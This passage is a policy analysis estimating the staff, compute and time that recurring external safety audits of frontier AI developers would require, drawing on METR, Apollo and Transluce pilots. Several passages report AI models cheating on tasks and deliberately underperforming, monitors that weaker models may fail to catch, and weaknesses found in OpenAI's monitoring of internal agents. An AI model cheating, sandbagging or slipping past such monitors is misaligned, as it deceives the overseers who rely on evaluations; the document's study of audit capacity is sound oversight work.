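The person-months in the table include time that evaluators spend obtaining evidence and arguing about it. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce first takes any disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A dispute that delayed the work by a week would use up a sixth of the pilot. Transluce has promised to report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which helps readers but gives Transluce more to write.

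Conversations with employees can save evaluators time, but restrictions on them make them less useful. OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

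Suppose an engineer mentioned that one monitor had missed part of the company's traffic for a month. Apollo would have to request a formal statement or search the logs for proof. If OpenAI declined to make the statement, Apollo could publish that fact, but it would still need other evidence to report the gap itself.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Access to Slack would give evaluators more to read, but by searching it they could quickly learn which questions to ask. Without it, they are more likely to spend days investigating the wrong things.

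Redactions create work near the end of a project. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR compiled a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

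They also make the work harder to reuse. A scientist who doubted METR's estimate could not check it against the redacted evidence. To provide a second opinion, one of the few other evaluators in the field would have to negotiate access to Anthropic and collect much of the evidence again, which could take another six person-months.

Transluce will have a similar problem with models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can test at least one of them but cannot publish the results. Time spent on such a model may still be worthwhile, because the board committee will receive an unredacted version of Transluce's findings.

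Staffing rules can slow the work as well. OpenAI has to approve the Transluce staff who take part, which makes it harder to replace someone who falls ill or leaves. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool, so similar conflicts will probably arise again.

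It is hard to say how much time all of this takes. If it took each of Apollo's six people one day a week, the pilot would lose almost five of its 24 person-months.

### Questions that more staff could not answer

Some limits prevent evaluators from answering a question at all. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion. A larger team could not have finished it without the data.

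A dispute about Apollo's pilot raises the same problem on a larger scale. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterized the initial access the company had intended to give, and that he was disappointed Apollo had tried to influence the decision while discussions continued, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

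The two accounts may partly concern different stages. OpenAI had said that Apollo would work in two stages, and the access it announced was for the first. If OpenAI widens access later, Apollo may lose only some time. But Meinke said the limit applied to the full scope, and even the first stage was supposed to include evidence such as unreleased models, training records and monitoring systems.

If the narrow scope held, Apollo could examine only part of the claim about training. If the work were divided equally among the claims, staff would have no evidence to examine during the 18 person-months set aside for the other three. Apollo could study the training in more depth or send people home early, but neither would answer the questions left out of scope. Waiting would also use up staff time, at about 1.4 person-months a week for six idle people.

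*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. That would be a disappointing result for 24 person-months of work, but Apollo has the right to describe the limits publicly, which would keep readers from mistaking an inconclusive result for a reassuring one.

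### Why the companies set limits

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this information privately and to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. It said the redactions in METR's study protected information that could accelerate other developers. This is a serious argument for anyone worried about the speed of AI development, since a detailed account of how Anthropic improves its models could help its rivals improve theirs.

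Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only within categories it defined in advance, but it also decides what information belongs in those categories. METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted information. This protects readers from being misled, but METR cannot overrule a redaction it considers unnecessary.

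Confidentiality is a better reason to limit what evaluators publish than what they see, because an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can read a sensitive document without passing it to a competitor. Security is a better reason to restrict access, particularly after METR's two incidents in 2026, because each additional person with access gives attackers another target. Developers can reduce that risk by having evaluators work on company equipment, as METR does at Anthropic.

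Another reason, according to OpenAI, is that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned. It also said that evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

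The critics reply that OpenAI promised more than this. Von Arx said the evaluators' access was very narrow and only two of the organizations seemed able to speak to employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and considers the evaluators credible, but thinks the program falls short of Altman's pledge. He hopes OpenAI will use it as a step toward something closer to that pledge.

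A cautious start would be easier to defend if OpenAI had set dates for widening access, though Transluce has an agreement in principle for a broader assessment in early 2027, with the details still open. The need for caution also has to be weighed against OpenAI's position on regulation. Faisal reports that the company resists government-led oversight, saying the government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and argues that outside organizations can do the checking. If the country is to rely on a few small organizations, their staff should not be kept waiting for access.

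Anthropic seems to give broader access, but Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models during its study. METR did most of that work before the October announcement, so its next project at Anthropic will be a better test of what employee-like access means in practice.

Anthropic has compared the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the institutions they oversee. But bank examiners have legal powers to obtain records, and a bank cannot end an examination because it objects to the questions. METR has to rely on its agreement with Anthropic.

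### What a compliance audit would add

The pilots start from questions about AI behavior rather than from promises in a safety framework, and most concern losing control of AI. The four arrangements at OpenAI are not designed to check its promises on biological weapons or cyberattacks, or whether the right people approved each release. An auditor would still need to check these parts of the framework even if every pilot went perfectly.

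Transluce comes closest at OpenAI, because it will judge how well the company's own tests work and can read documents from its safety cases. But it could find that a test was excellent without learning that OpenAI had skipped it before a release.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report came closer to an audit question when it considered whether models had crossed the early warning threshold. An auditor could use that judgment to check whether Anthropic had taken the steps its framework required. But the review covered one section of one report, and an audit covering the year would also have to examine the other risks and the company's procedures.

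Several parts of an audit would probably take less time than these pilots. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a meeting took place, whereas Apollo needs months to study whether training encourages subversion. The 24 person-months are almost twice the 12.5 estimated for each company in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered a wider range of evidence, so a broad audit could take less time than a narrow investigation.

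The companies are also hard to compare using these pilots, because METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic while the evaluators at OpenAI are studying alignment and monitoring. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare. An auditor of several developers would need to use the same method for each and repeat it often enough to notice changes.

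Following up on earlier findings would also take time. Bot Mutiny reported that METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents during their three-week exercise. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes. In a recurring audit, the evaluators would have to test the fixes before telling the public that the problem was solved.

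## An estimate of the people, compute and time that recurring audits need

No evaluator appears to have completed a full compliance audit of a frontier developer, let alone repeated one on a schedule. Any estimate of the work therefore has to combine proposals for what an auditor would do with narrower projects whose staffing is public, such as METR's study at Anthropic. On that evidence, METR and Apollo Research could probably manage one fairly shallow audit a year at each of six companies, but they could not manage deep audits of twelve companies and a check at every major release.

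### What an auditor would do

Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a compliance review. In the cheapest, a large accounting firm reads high-level documents and grades the company against the wording of its safety framework. In a more ambitious review, the firm also interviews staff and hires an evaluator such as METR to help check the main commitments against a short list of controls. A comprehensive review adds technical evidence and several kinds of specialist, and uses a much longer list of controls.

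They give no price or duration for any of these, but they say that fees usually rise with the time spent, and that a review may take longer if the relevant information is scattered across several teams. Some costs stay the same however narrow the review is. A developer can reduce the work by appointing one employee to deal with the reviewers, and by reviewing itself first to find the obvious problems.

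The grading method also affects how much work an audit takes. Marking each control yes or no is fairly quick once somebody has written the controls. Homewood and colleagues also consider scoring each of the company's processes on a five-level scale, from improvised to continually improving. They conclude that this approach, which would first require someone to define every level for every process, probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

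Brundage and colleagues give audit prices, which they call loose estimates with very high uncertainty. They divide audits into four assurance levels, based on how deep an audit goes and how much confidence its findings deserve. The last column of the table converts their prices into staff time at the $50,000 per person-month assumed earlier for METR.

| Assurance level | Duration | What the auditor examines | Estimated cost | Person-months |
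|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system, selected documents, interviews with key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | 6–12 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Key systems in more depth, samples of logs, full safety cases, past incidents, staff from several departments | $1 million or more | 20 or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | 60 a year at $3 million |
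| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | 60 a year at $3 million |

The conversion treats the whole price as staff cost, so it overstates the staff time if the price also covers compute. The resulting range still fits the projects of 2026 fairly well. METR's study at Anthropic took about 6.3 person-months, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI should take 24 if all six people work on it full time. The estimate of 12.5 person-months per company for METR's Frontier Risk Report also falls in the range, but it uses the same assumed cost per person-month, so it is not an independent check.

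For a compliance audit, the step from level 1 to level 2 matters most. At level 1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust and can miss gaps between what its documents describe and what its staff do, though finding those gaps is the audit's main purpose. A developer could therefore buy a $300,000 audit that left largely open whether its staff do what its documents describe. At level 2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and reads the records of its decisions, which is enough to confirm, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model.

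Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and agreed on standard methods. They did not think level 3 would be ready before early 2027, so the estimates below leave out levels 3 and 4.

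### How long evaluators get with a new model

Besides examining the company, an auditor may have to test each new model, and developers have often allowed little time for that. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-release access ranging from less than a week to more than 20 business days. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

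The length of the testing window determines which tests evaluators can run. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses using existing tests, but usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. With a longer window, the developer may have to delay its release and assign employees to support the evaluators. The model may also change so much in those weeks that customers receive a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

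Twenty business days is four weeks. In the past year the shortest gap between major releases was 12 days at Anthropic and 26 days at OpenAI, so an evaluator that took the full four weeks would sometimes have had to start on the next model before finishing the previous one. It would have needed two teams for one developer at those times.

Auditors can save time by testing most models lightly. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by Britain's AI Security Institute before February 2025, describes such a system. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. If they show a worrying increase in ability, staff spend another week or two on manual tests. If the increase is large, experts test the model extensively, which can take several weeks. The institute did not yet know how often the quick tests would miss something that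 the slower ones would catch.

None of these windows has a standard team size. Two people working for two weeks would put in about one person-month, and three people working for 20 business days would put in almost three. The estimates below assume three person-months for a release check, because a check that meets the European standard is more likely to satisfy a regulator.

### The staffing formula

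The number of staff an evaluator needs depends on six inputs:

*staff needed = D × (f × a + r × e) ÷ (12 × u)*

- *D* is the number of developers;
- *f* is the number of scheduled audits of each developer a year;
- *a* is the person-months in one audit;
- *r* is the average number of major releases per developer a year;
- *e* is the person-months in one release check;
- *u* is the audit share, the fraction of staff time that goes to audits.

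The part before the division sign gives the person-months of audit work in a year. Dividing by 12 × *u* gives the size of the whole organization, including its managers, researchers and security staff.

The three cases below use the low, middle and high counts of companies and releases worked out earlier, with an audit share of 25%. The results are an original estimate, not figures from METR, Apollo or any developer.

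In the low case, each of the six signatories of the White House accord has one audit a year at the bottom of level 1:

*6 × (1 × 6) ÷ (12 × 0.25) = 36 ÷ 3 = 12 people*

In the middle case, all twelve companies with published frameworks have one audit a year, and each audit takes as much work as METR's assessment of one company for the Frontier Risk Report:

*12 × (1 × 12.5) ÷ (12 × 0.25) = 150 ÷ 3 = 50 people*

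In the high case, each of the twelve has a level 2 audit as large as Apollo's pilot, and evaluators also check all 22 major releases, an average of 1.83 per company:

*12 × (1 × 24 + 1.83 × 3) ÷ (12 × 0.25) ≈ 354 ÷ 3 = 118 people*

METR had about 35 staff in August 2026 and Apollo listed 37, about 72 in total. By headcount alone, the two could handle the low case easily and the middle case with some staff to spare, but they would need about 46 more people for the high case.

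In the middle case, Apollo would spend a quarter of its staff time on audits, or 111 person-months a year. If the evaluations team did all of this work, it would have about 21 person-months left for everything else, less than the pilot at OpenAI needs. Apollo would therefore have to give up most of its other evaluations or move people from research and the product to audits.

The depth of the audits could also vary, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. If the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had audits of 24 person-months and the other eight had audits of six, the total would be 144 person-months, or 48 people, slightly less than in the middle case. That seems a better use of staff, because the deepest audits would go to the companies whose models are probably the most dangerous.

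A law covering fewer companies could produce a similar total. If the Massachusetts bill covered the six signatories, each would need an annual audit and three evaluations a year. At 12.5 person-months per audit and three per evaluation, the work would come to 129 person-months, or 43 people.

### Which input matters most

The staff needed in the middle case doubles if the number of developers, the number of scheduled audits or the work in each audit doubles, or if the audit share halves. The inputs therefore differ mainly in how uncertain they are. The next table starts from the middle case, which needs 50 people, and changes one input at a time.

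| Input | Range | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Person-months per audit | 6 to 24 | 24 to 96 |
| Developers | 4 to 20 | 17 to 83 |
| Audit share | 0.5 to 0.15 | 25 to 83 |
| Scheduled audits per developer | 1 to 2 a year | 50 to 100 |
| Release checks | None, or 22 of three person-months each | 50 to 72 |

The amount of work in each audit affects the estimate more than any other input, even the number of developers at its widest count. It also has the least evidence behind it, because all the projects used to estimate it had other purposes. If each audit took 60 person-months, the rough figure for level 3, the middle case would need 240 people. The choice of assurance level therefore largely determines how many auditors the field has to find.

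If a company's second audit took a quarter less time than its first, the middle case would need about 38 people in the second year instead of 50. Changes to the frameworks would offset some of that saving.

Release checks add less to the staff needed than the pace of releases might suggest. Checking all 22 models at three person-months each would take 66 person-months, less than three audits the size of Apollo's pilot would need. If evaluators gave 15 of the models a light check of one person-month and the other seven the full three, the total would fall to 36 person-months, and the high case would need 108 people instead of 118.

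The audit share is the easiest input to misread. The high case requires 138 more person-months than METR and Apollo could supply with a quarter of their staff time. Filling that gap takes 46 people if new staff also spend a quarter of their time on audits, but about 12 if they do only audits. The number needed is probably closer to 12, at least at first, because an organization that hires auditors does not need to hire three researchers or managers for each of them. But auditors who never did research would depend on colleagues to keep their tests up to date.

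The formula also leaves out incident investigations and the time of developers' own employees. Six investigations a year at three person-months each would add another six people at the same audit share. Homewood and colleagues expect legal teams in particular to spend time supervising what reviewers see. Smaller companies such as Magic may find it harder to spare this time than to pay the auditor's fee.

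### Two simple checks

Two calculations with fewer assumptions give results of about the same size. The first takes Apollo's pilot as the model for an audit and repeats it once a year at each of the six signatories:

*6 companies × 24 person-months = 144 person-months*

That is 12 people if they work only on audits, 24 if they spend half their time on them, and 48 if they spend a quarter. Two organizations with 72 staff could probably supply 12 full-time auditors for the one family of risks in the pilot, but covering more risks would probably take more people.

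The second calculation replaces annual audits with permanent teams, each the size of METR's team at Anthropic. Six people at each of the six signatories would require 36 people, about as many as METR's entire staff in August 2026. METR would have nobody left to manage them, protect their data or write new tests.

A permanent team might not need six full-time people. METR's study at Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half. At that rate, six companies would need 15 people, close to the 12 full-time auditors in the first calculation, and a permanent team would also be there when a new model appeared or something went wrong. Two or three people might not keep up with a company of Google's size, though, because METR's study had only one main question.

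### When several releases come together

Release checks need more people in the busiest weeks than the annual average suggests. The 22 release checks in the high case would occupy five and a half full-time people if developers spread their launches evenly. But in November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released three major models within ten days. Assigning three people to each model for 20 business days would have required nine people at once. An evaluator with five or six could have cut the checks short, started one of them late or taken people off an annual audit.

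Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly such delays can grow. Let *b* be the fraction of its time that an audit team is busy. In a simple model, one team takes jobs in the order they arrive, the jobs arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. Then:

*average wait = b ÷ (1 − b) × average job length*

If the team is busy half the time, a new job waits one job length on average before anyone starts it. If the team is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is four job lengths, and at 90% it is nine. With release checks that take four weeks each, the wait at 90% is 36 weeks. At its pace of the past year, Anthropic would release about five more major models in that time.

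The wait grows so fast because a team that is nearly always busy has little time to catch up. One long job delays all the jobs behind it, and more arrive before the team clears the backlog. A team that is busy 90% of the time is a poor choice for work that has to finish before a launch, even though it may look efficient to a manager.

Real audits would differ from the model. If every job took the same time, the average wait would be half as long. Evaluators can also schedule annual audits for quieter months and put the most capable AI models first. But waits would be longer than the formula gives if releases cluster more than random arrivals do. A developer may also launch without waiting, in which case the evaluator would be checking a model that customers already had.

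These delays also affect the staffing estimates, which assume that audits fill all the time set aside for them. In the queueing model, that would mean *b* = 1, and the backlog would grow without limit. Keeping auditors busy three-quarters of the time would raise the middle case from 50 people to 67 and the high case from 118 to 157. METR and Apollo together have 72 people, so the middle case would then use nearly all the audit time they could offer.

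METR and Apollo could fill the spare time with research, which gives them an advantage over a firm that only does audits. This works less well for research with its own deadlines, or for people working inside one developer when another releases a model.

### Compute

Compute needs its own estimate because it does not rise in proportion to the number of auditors. Evaluators have published very little about it. The best figure is the roughly $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation. Bot Mutiny reported that METR also had free tokens for its study at Anthropic and used them mostly for data analysis, but the amount is not public.

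Suppose that each annual audit uses $400,000 of compute and each release check uses $100,000. The second number is a guess. The cost of compute can then be set beside the cost of the staff time spent on the audits, at $50,000 per person-month:

| Case | Compute a year | Staff time a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 × $400,000 = $2.4 million | 36 person-months, $1.8 million |
| Middle | 12 × $400,000 = $4.8 million | 150 person-months, $7.5 million |
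| High | 12 × $400,000 + 22 × $100,000 = $7 million | 354 person-months, $17.7 million |

The low figure for compute is probably an overestimate. A level 1 audit with six person-months of staff time and $400,000 of compute would cost $700,000, more than the top of the range that Brundage and colleagues give. An auditor who mainly read documents and interviewed staff would also need far less compute than investigators who had to search more than a thousand long transcripts. The high figure could well be an underestimate, because a level 2 auditor also has to repeat some of the developer's tests.

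Auditors can save time and compute by choosing which tests to repeat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practice of the frontier developers that belong to the Forum. Assessors sometimes rerun a whole set of evaluations, but more often they repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A full repeat takes substantial time and compute, and the results may still not match exactly, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

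Automation may not make audits cheaper. Brundage and colleagues expect it to lower costs over time, but add that auditors may need more computing power as the consequences of missing a problem become more serious, and this could cancel the saving. If AI agents did more of the reading, an auditor could examine all of a company's logs instead of a sample, which would improve the audit but probably make it more expensive.

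Audits need a high enough rate limit as well as credits, because developers restrict how fast evaluators can use a model. OpenAI raised METR's limit tenfold during the Hugging Face investigation. If the agents used all the available capacity, reading that took them one day at the end would have taken ten days at the start. In a six-day investigation, the limit matters as much as the value of the credits.

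Evaluators could buy the compute to test models already on sale, but developers have to supply it for unreleased ones. Developers will probably also have to supply the compute when auditors use AI to read confidential records, because they are unlikely to let an auditor send those records to another company's AI. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should receive enough compute to run tests in parallel and repeat them, and the European Code of Practice requires its signatories to give evaluators adequate resources.

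Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House accord, but METR does not list them among the companies that have given it access and tokens. If either chose METR as its auditor, the company and METR might have to agree on the supply of compute before the first test.

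## Ways to enlarge audit capacity

METR and Apollo Research could meet the middle estimate of demand with their current staff, but the high estimate would require about 46 more people, or about 12 if the new staff only did audits. The two organizations could try to hire these people, use better software, leave part of the work to other firms or governments, or make each audit smaller. Some of these changes could start within weeks, while others would take years.

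### Larger specialist evaluators

Frontier developers could easily afford the audits. At the rates assumed earlier, staff and compute for the high case cost $24.7 million a year, or about $2 million for each of the twelve companies. The money could come from donors, fees that each developer pays its auditor, an industry-wide levy or government contracts. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends funding government institutes and outside auditors through a mix of public budgets and industry fees.

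A levy would probably suit METR better than fees. METR refuses money from AI companies, but a government could collect the levy and hire METR itself, so no developer would choose or pay its own auditor. METR would still have to decide whether its policy allowed it to accept such money. Its small advisory contract with the European AI Office could be a precedent for accepting public money, though that contract does not cover audits.

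Government contracting can be slow because an agency usually has to invite bids before it can appoint anyone. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments keep a pool of accredited experts and agree on terms with them in advance. A regulator could then send auditors to a developer soon after an incident without inviting new bids.

These kinds of funding all relieve a shortage of money, but METR has no such shortage at its present size. More money will add auditors only as fast as the evaluators can find and train them. Apollo listed 15 more people after May 2026 than it had before January. If METR and Apollo each added 15 people a year, they would need about a year and a half to add 46 between them, and the last recruits would then need some months of training. Twelve full-time auditors could be in place much sooner, perhaps by the end of 2027 even if hiring went badly.

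New staff might not do audits, though. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has too little capacity to measure every public model promptly and may skip some releases. Researchers who joined METR to study AI could reasonably want to clear that backlog first. A donor or government that wanted audits would have to pay for audits specifically, and perhaps for people who do nothing else.

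Independence rules could also slow the growth of audit capacity. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A researcher who left Anthropic for METR might have to wait before auditing Anthropic. This is less of a problem for an evaluator with several clients, since the researcher could audit Google or Meta first.

### Shared tools and automation

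Shared software can save evaluators time before they hire anyone. An evaluator who writes a test in a common framework can run it on many models, and other evaluators can reuse it. Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, is one such framework and is open source. METR's Hawk platform is also open to others. A new organization that adopts these tools can spend its first months writing tests instead of building infrastructure.

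Switching tools takes extra work at first, however. When METR moved its tests from a framework called Vivaria to Inspect, it re-evaluated models under the new setup so that readers could compare their scores, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The switch saves effort later, when the evaluator can add each new model to a working system.

Evaluators can also use AI to read test records. METR uses automated monitors to catch models that cheat or deliberately underperform. In research published in January 2026, it gave AI agents an additional task to pursue alongside an ordinary one and had another model look for signs of the additional task. The detection rate depended on the relative strength of the two models. This could be a problem for auditors of unreleased models, because the strongest publicly available model may be weaker than the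 one they are examining. They would then have to get access to a stronger monitor from the developer or accept that the AI will miss more.

People still have to check the results. METR at first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from cheating, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about six hours. OpenAI recommends that evaluators review samples for cheating, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance in every assessment. Automation can shorten this review by picking out suspicious cases, but auditors still have to repeat the review for later models.

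Automation does not relieve a shortage of compute either. When the AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens on a cyberattack exercise instead of 10 million, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. An auditor with a small budget could therefore conclude that a model was safer than it is. If a similar increase in tokens raised the assumed compute cost of a release check from $100,000 to $1 million, compute for 22 releases would cost $22 million, more than all the staff time in the high case.

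The hardest work to automate is designing the tests. By January 2026, METR's test suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could create similar software tasks long enough to measure the newest agents properly. METR's update of 20 November 2026 did include much longer tasks. Eleven people contributed to it, equal to almost a third of METR's staff in August, though some may have worked on it only part time.

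Longer tasks are harder to measure partly because somebody has to find out how long they take a person. Suppose that METR wanted 50 new tasks of 100 hours each and paid one expert to complete each task once:

*50 tasks × 100 hours = 5,000 hours ≈ 31 person-months*

That is more than Apollo's entire pilot at OpenAI, and a single attempt per task would give only a rough figure. METR can instead estimate a task's length, which is much cheaper, but any error in the estimate carries over into the model's score. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates.

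AI may eventually take over some of the work of designing evaluations. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That bar is presumably lower than the standard for evaluations METR's researchers would want to use. If the improvement continues, AI may write decent first drafts of evaluations within a year or two.

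In another test, METR had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. This result is more worrying for auditors who hope to delegate their judgment, because judging a developer's safety case probably requires some of the same skills. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain hard to establish trends on tasks without a clear right answer. Auditors may therefore find it hard to tell when AI has become good enough to judge safety cases, even if it improves quickly.

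Over the next year, shared tools and automation should mostly save staff time on running tests and reading the results. This would help most with release checks, where evaluators repeat similar tests on one model after another, and less with interviewing, negotiating access and writing findings that a developer may dispute.

### Dividing the work among firms

Many parts of a compliance audit do not require an AI expert. An accounting firm can check whether the right people approved a release, and a security firm can try to break into the systems that hold a model. METR or Apollo would then need only to test the model and make the judgments that depend on those tests.

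*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of audit work. Governance audits are the cheapest because they use established methods and consist mostly of interviews and document review. Audits of the systems around a model, such as access controls and monitoring, cost more but can draw on ordinary IT and security skills. Audits of the models require scarce specialists, and the findings go out of date fastest.

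In the first half of 2024, Stein and colleagues estimated how much staff time each task in an audit would take one to three years later, assuming the risks are high. The main tasks add up to between one and nine person-months for a governance audit, and between 3.5 and nine for a cybersecurity audit. Other firms could do nearly all of this work. In the middle case, each audit takes 12.5 person-months. If other firms took over five of those, the specialist evaluators would need 30 people instead of 50.

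If each firm checks only its own part, they could all miss a mismatch between the parts. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit bureau Equifax, which suffered a major data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but had not patched vulnerabilities it knew about. A firm that read only the documents could have given it a good grade.

A consortium with one lead auditor could reduce this danger. Brundage and colleagues suggest both consortia and subcontracting where no single organization has all the expertise. The lead auditor would compare the procedures the accountants read about with the behavior the specialists observed. This comparison and the coordination of several firms take time, so the arrangement would save at most the 20 people calculated above. But it could begin with the first audits under the White House accord, because the accounting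 and security firms already exist.

Evaluators can also save time by agreeing on common terms. METR helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum in the winter of 2025–26. Its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). With such a standard, an evaluator can start negotiations from terms that others have already accepted, and a developer will find it harder to play evaluators off against one another. But the standard does not oblige a developer to agree, and Apollo and OpenAI were still disputing access in December 2026.

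Apollo's idea of using one outside team for several developers would also reduce the total staff needed. Few customers choose a product because its maker is good at detecting scheming, so each developer has little commercial reason to build a large team of its own.

A single team may not be able to do all the audit work, even for scheming alone. According to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), testing unfinished models, inspecting training data and reviewing the developer's decisions may require quite different skills and therefore different outside organizations.

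A developer might also object to an evaluator who learns its secrets and then audits a rival. It can protect large collections of data by keeping them on its own computers and limiting what evaluators copy, but an evaluator would still remember an important idea about how to train a model, which might take only a sentence to pass on. Apollo Research replies that other industries accept this risk. Chip factories handle designs from competing clients, and financial auditors see confidential information about many companies. Confidentiality agreements would probably satisfy some developers, but others may insist on separate teams, which would reduce the saving.

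Apollo's proposal could also save some of the days spent testing a finished model just before launch, because evaluators could examine the training while it is under way. Apollo also suggests that a developer could run a fixed set of outside tests on its own unfinished models and send the evaluator the records. The developer would supply the compute and much of the labor, and could start immediately. But the evaluator could not follow up a strange answer with a new question, so this works better as a first check than as a full examination.

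### New auditors and a body to oversee them

Consultancies and start-ups could do more than the routine parts of an audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that businesses are competing to evaluate frontier AI while the companies wait for rules from Washington. These businesses may be able to win this work because some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers.

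Large firms could quickly relieve the shortage of people, at least in headcount. The 354 person-months in the high case amount to about 30 full-time auditors, and a big consultancy could assign that many far more easily than METR could hire them. It is less clear how many of the consultancy's staff can judge whether an AI agent is hiding something. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its responses vary. Experience with such questions would be useful in an audit, but it differs from experience with catastrophic risks.

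If developers choose among many new firms, some will be tempted to pick the most lenient one. Outsiders would then learn little about safety from the additional reports. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with tiers and endorsements for different specialties. A security firm could qualify to examine a developer's defenses without showing that it can test for scheming. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices, which might persuade cautious firms to enter the field.

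One proposal would add a nonprofit body to audit the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies on American stock markets. The government would have to approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The number of auditors could then grow without leaving each developer to judge the auditors' quality.

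Such a body would also need experts, and it would compete with METR and Apollo for some of them. It should need only a few, because checking an audit takes less time than doing one. If it repeated a tenth of the audit work in the high case, it would need about 35 person-months a year, or three full-time people, plus managers and lawyers. Writing the first standards could take longer, since it is hard to accredit an auditor before anyone has agreed on what a good audit is.

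New firms could start by auditing records and security in early 2027, but accreditation will probably take at least another year. Until then, a developer could pair a new firm with an experienced evaluator. Anthropic already uses Accenture and METR, though it has not hired them for a joint compliance audit.

Developers have more experts and compute than any auditor. In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. This could quickly relieve auditors' shortages of both experts and compute. But Curi reports that some people think the leading companies compete too fiercely for it to work. A company that redacts METR's findings to avoid helping its rivals is unlikely to let those rivals examine the evidence directly.

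### Government bodies

Governments could employ the auditors themselves. Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, in fields such as aviation, medical devices and nuclear security, to find out when governments do this. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where mistakes could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the evidence was sensitive, checking was expensive and a few companies dominated the market. Most of these conditions apply to frontier AI, at least if the warnings about catastrophic risks are right. The study did not measure which regimes worked best, so it is better evidence of what governments usually do than of what they should do.

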